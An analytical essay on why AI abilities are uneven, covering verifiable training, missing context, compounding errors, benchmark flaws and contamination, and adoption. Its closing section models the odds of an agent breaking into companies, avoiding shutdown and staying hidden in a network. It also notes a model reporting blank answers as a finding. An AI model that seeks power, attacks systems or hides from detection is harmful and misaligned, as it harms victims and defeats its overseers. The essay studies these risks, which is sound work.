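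Judgement had improved less. The company Every, which has about 30 people, tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own coding, writing and design work, and nobody there adopted it as their main model. Staff complained that it stopped too soon on larger coding projects. They were comparing it with other frontier models, so it could still have been useful.

### Training on what a program can check

Training works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. If this explains the unevenness, models should have improved faster once developers relied more on this kind of training.

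Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. However, reasoning models spend longer on each answer, which by itself raises scores. The index also consists largely of tests that a program can mark, so it can't show how much other skills improved.

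Money may matter as much as ease of checking. Epoch AI notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. By these figures, the total wage bill is roughly nine times as large for software, so an AI developer would have good reason to work on coding first even if articles were just as easy to check.

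Persuasion is hard to reconcile with this explanation. No program can check whether a listener has changed their mind, yet chatbots beat champion debaters. A program can easily check whether a player has won Slay the Spire, but the best models won far less often than top players at the hardest difficulty. Developers may not have trained their models on that game. If so, performance depends on what developers choose to train on, and ease of checking is only one reason for that choice.

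### Context that workers have to find

Workers often have to find context that test designers supply. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* uses this difference to explain why models did much better on GDPval's detailed requests than on freelance projects with vaguer instructions.

Ho's attempt to have Claude Opus 4.5 write an article for Epoch's newsletter shows that supplying context later is not always enough. He gave it the data and earlier articles as examples, then about forty comments in two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather start again. Some of the missing context was presumably knowledge he had never written down.

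Even a model with all the necessary context may suit one company's work and not another's. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that developers should report results by type of task so that buyers can weight them to match their own work. For example, a model that got 95% of drafting tasks and 40% of record-reconciliation tasks right would score 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. In an office where nine tasks in ten are reconciliation and the rest are drafting, it would get 45.5% right.

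Missing context can't explain some of the mistakes, because all the relevant facts were available. The footnotes in Ho's article were on the screen, and GPT-6 Astra had access to the blank answers that it reported as a finding in Epoch's pilot experiment.

### Errors that compound

As in the simulated attacks, one bad step can ruin a long job. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it would do so about 82% of the time. An agent that made mistakes on 5% of steps but noticed and fixed four out of five of them would do equally well. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore make an agent that usually fails succeed most of the time.

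METR's data allow a test of this idea. If mistakes struck at a constant rate, the chance of success would halve with every additional stretch of work equal to the 50% horizon:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. The constant-rate formula predicts that an agent will succeed on 6% of tasks four times as long as the horizon and 84% of tasks a quarter as long. METR's fitted curve, with its average slope of 0.6, gives 23% and 77%. Agents therefore seem to do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the constant-rate formula predicts, although METR assumed the general shape of its curve.

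The results on individual tasks are stronger evidence. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed in all six at another third. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six would end the same way only about 3% of the time. Many of the failures must therefore come from something in the task that the model can't do. Compounding also doesn't explain why agents did no worse on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones.

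### The steps that remain

Suppose that AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would go only five times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before. This fits software data, where a large increase in new code led to a much smaller increase in releases.

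The cap also rises faster as AI takes over more of the work. Going from 50% to 60% of a job raises the cap from 2 to 2.5, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20. Philip Trammell of Stanford makes a similar argument about sequences of tasks, according to Windfall Trust. He thinks automation has large effects only once AI can do most of a sequence, so those effects should arrive later and more suddenly than the usual economic models predict.

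People can easily underestimate how many steps remain. Epoch's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. Ho expects that if AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-ups. Someone who thought the job consisted of writing questions would therefore predict its automation too early.

This explains why people who use AI may gain little time overall, but not why an agent that attempts a whole project by itself produces work a client would reject.

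### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Some test scores are wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name.

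That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. Most of the flaws caused tests to reject correct solutions, so models scored lower than they should have.

Leaked answers had the opposite effect. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix for a task when given little more than its ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6 percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one shows that it had memorized the software's release notes.

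OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because passing all the others would give a score of only about 70%. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

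A fix that passes a sound test may still not be good enough for the people who use the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also approved only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes.

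Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a rejected fix. For that reason, METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

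Bad tests can make progress in coding look faster or slower than it is, but they don't explain the successful attacks on AISI's new range or a proof of an open problem, which had no existing answer for a model to memorise.

### Slow adoption

Companies have to choose tools, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so AI may be able to do much more work than it currently does. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, calls people who hold this view "the patient" and names the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as representatives. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that in experiments, people's work is moving towards checking AI output, but that this change is barely visible in labour-market data. Slow adoption would explain the difference, but we would also see it if the experimental results don't carry over to ordinary jobs.

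Tests of whole projects help separate slow adoption from limited ability. An agent that fails a freelance project in a test has already been put to work, so the failure can't be blamed on hesitant managers or lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic also adopt their own models before anyone else, yet in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed under half of even its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Slow adoption may explain why so many companies gain little from tasks that AI already does well, but it doesn't explain these failures.

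### A lag or a lasting gap

Some people expect the unevenness to matter less over time because human ability is roughly fixed while AI keeps improving. An AI could remain much worse at running a shop than at mathematics and still become better than any human at both. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, attributes this view to Tomas Pueyo in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, but doubts it. He thinks the frontier may be so jagged that AI never covers everything people do.

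Most of the explanations are compatible with either outcome, but each suggests something to look for:

| Explanation | Evidence of a lag | Evidence of a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks | Models improve at unusual tasks that nobody trained them on | Every new skill needs its own training data, and some outcomes take years to judge |
| Missing context | Agents with months of a company's records match its staff | Agents still fail with the same records |
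| Compounding errors | 80% time horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons | 80% horizons stay at a few minutes |
| Remaining steps | Output jumps when agents take over checking | The last steps require a person, for legal or other reasons |
| Slow adoption | New companies built around agents overtake older ones | They do no better |

Flawed tests are missing from the table because they affect what people believe about AI more than what it can do.

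The best evidence of a lag comes from computer use. METR's time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but growing at about the same rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind software. If horizons doubled only twice a year, as Epoch AI assumed in February, the delay would be about three years. Ho's forecasts were similar. He gave AI an even chance of doing his three test tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected his work to have shifted to something else by then.

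The evidence that the gap will last is weaker but harder to dismiss. The share of fixes that maintainers would accept grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed automatic tests. Chance could explain this difference, and it shrank when METR included only the best models at each date. OpenAI's reported success rates on its own research tasks are stronger evidence against a temporary lag, because they imply that the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

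### Where one success is enough

An actor seeking power doesn't always need the reliability that a business needs. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company and attacks 100 companies, it has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. An agent that keeps accounts and gets each entry right 99% of the time is far more reliable at each step, but it still isn't good enough for its job. In 1,000 entries, it makes about ten mistakes, and its chance of making none is 0.004%.

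Failed attacks can expose the attacker, though. If 2% of failures led to somebody identifying the attacker and shutting them down, the attacker would have about a 72% chance of succeeding first. If 20% did, the chance would be 21%. Unreliable agents are therefore most useful where victims rarely notice or report a failed attempt.

Attackers also avoid some of the other limits. The training problem hardly applies, since the result of an attempted break-in is usually easy to check. An exploit doesn't have to meet a maintainer's standards for tidiness or pass legal review. Once inside a network, an agent can read internal documents and messages, which supply much of the context an outsider lacks. Slow adoption is little obstacle to a small criminal group or an AI company using its own models, but it would hold back an army or a ministry much as it does a large firm.

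A thief still has to turn stolen data into money, and anyone who sells products or develops better AI faces the same remaining steps and missing context as any other company. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks from AI that can sustain itself indefinitely, and note that these abilities may not arrive at the same time as general intelligence.

Keeping power is more like bookkeeping than winning a contest, because it requires consistent success over time. An agent hiding in a network, for example, has to avoid discovery every day. If it had a 1% chance of being discovered each day, it would have a 37% chance of remaining hidden after 100 days and less than a 3% chance after a year.
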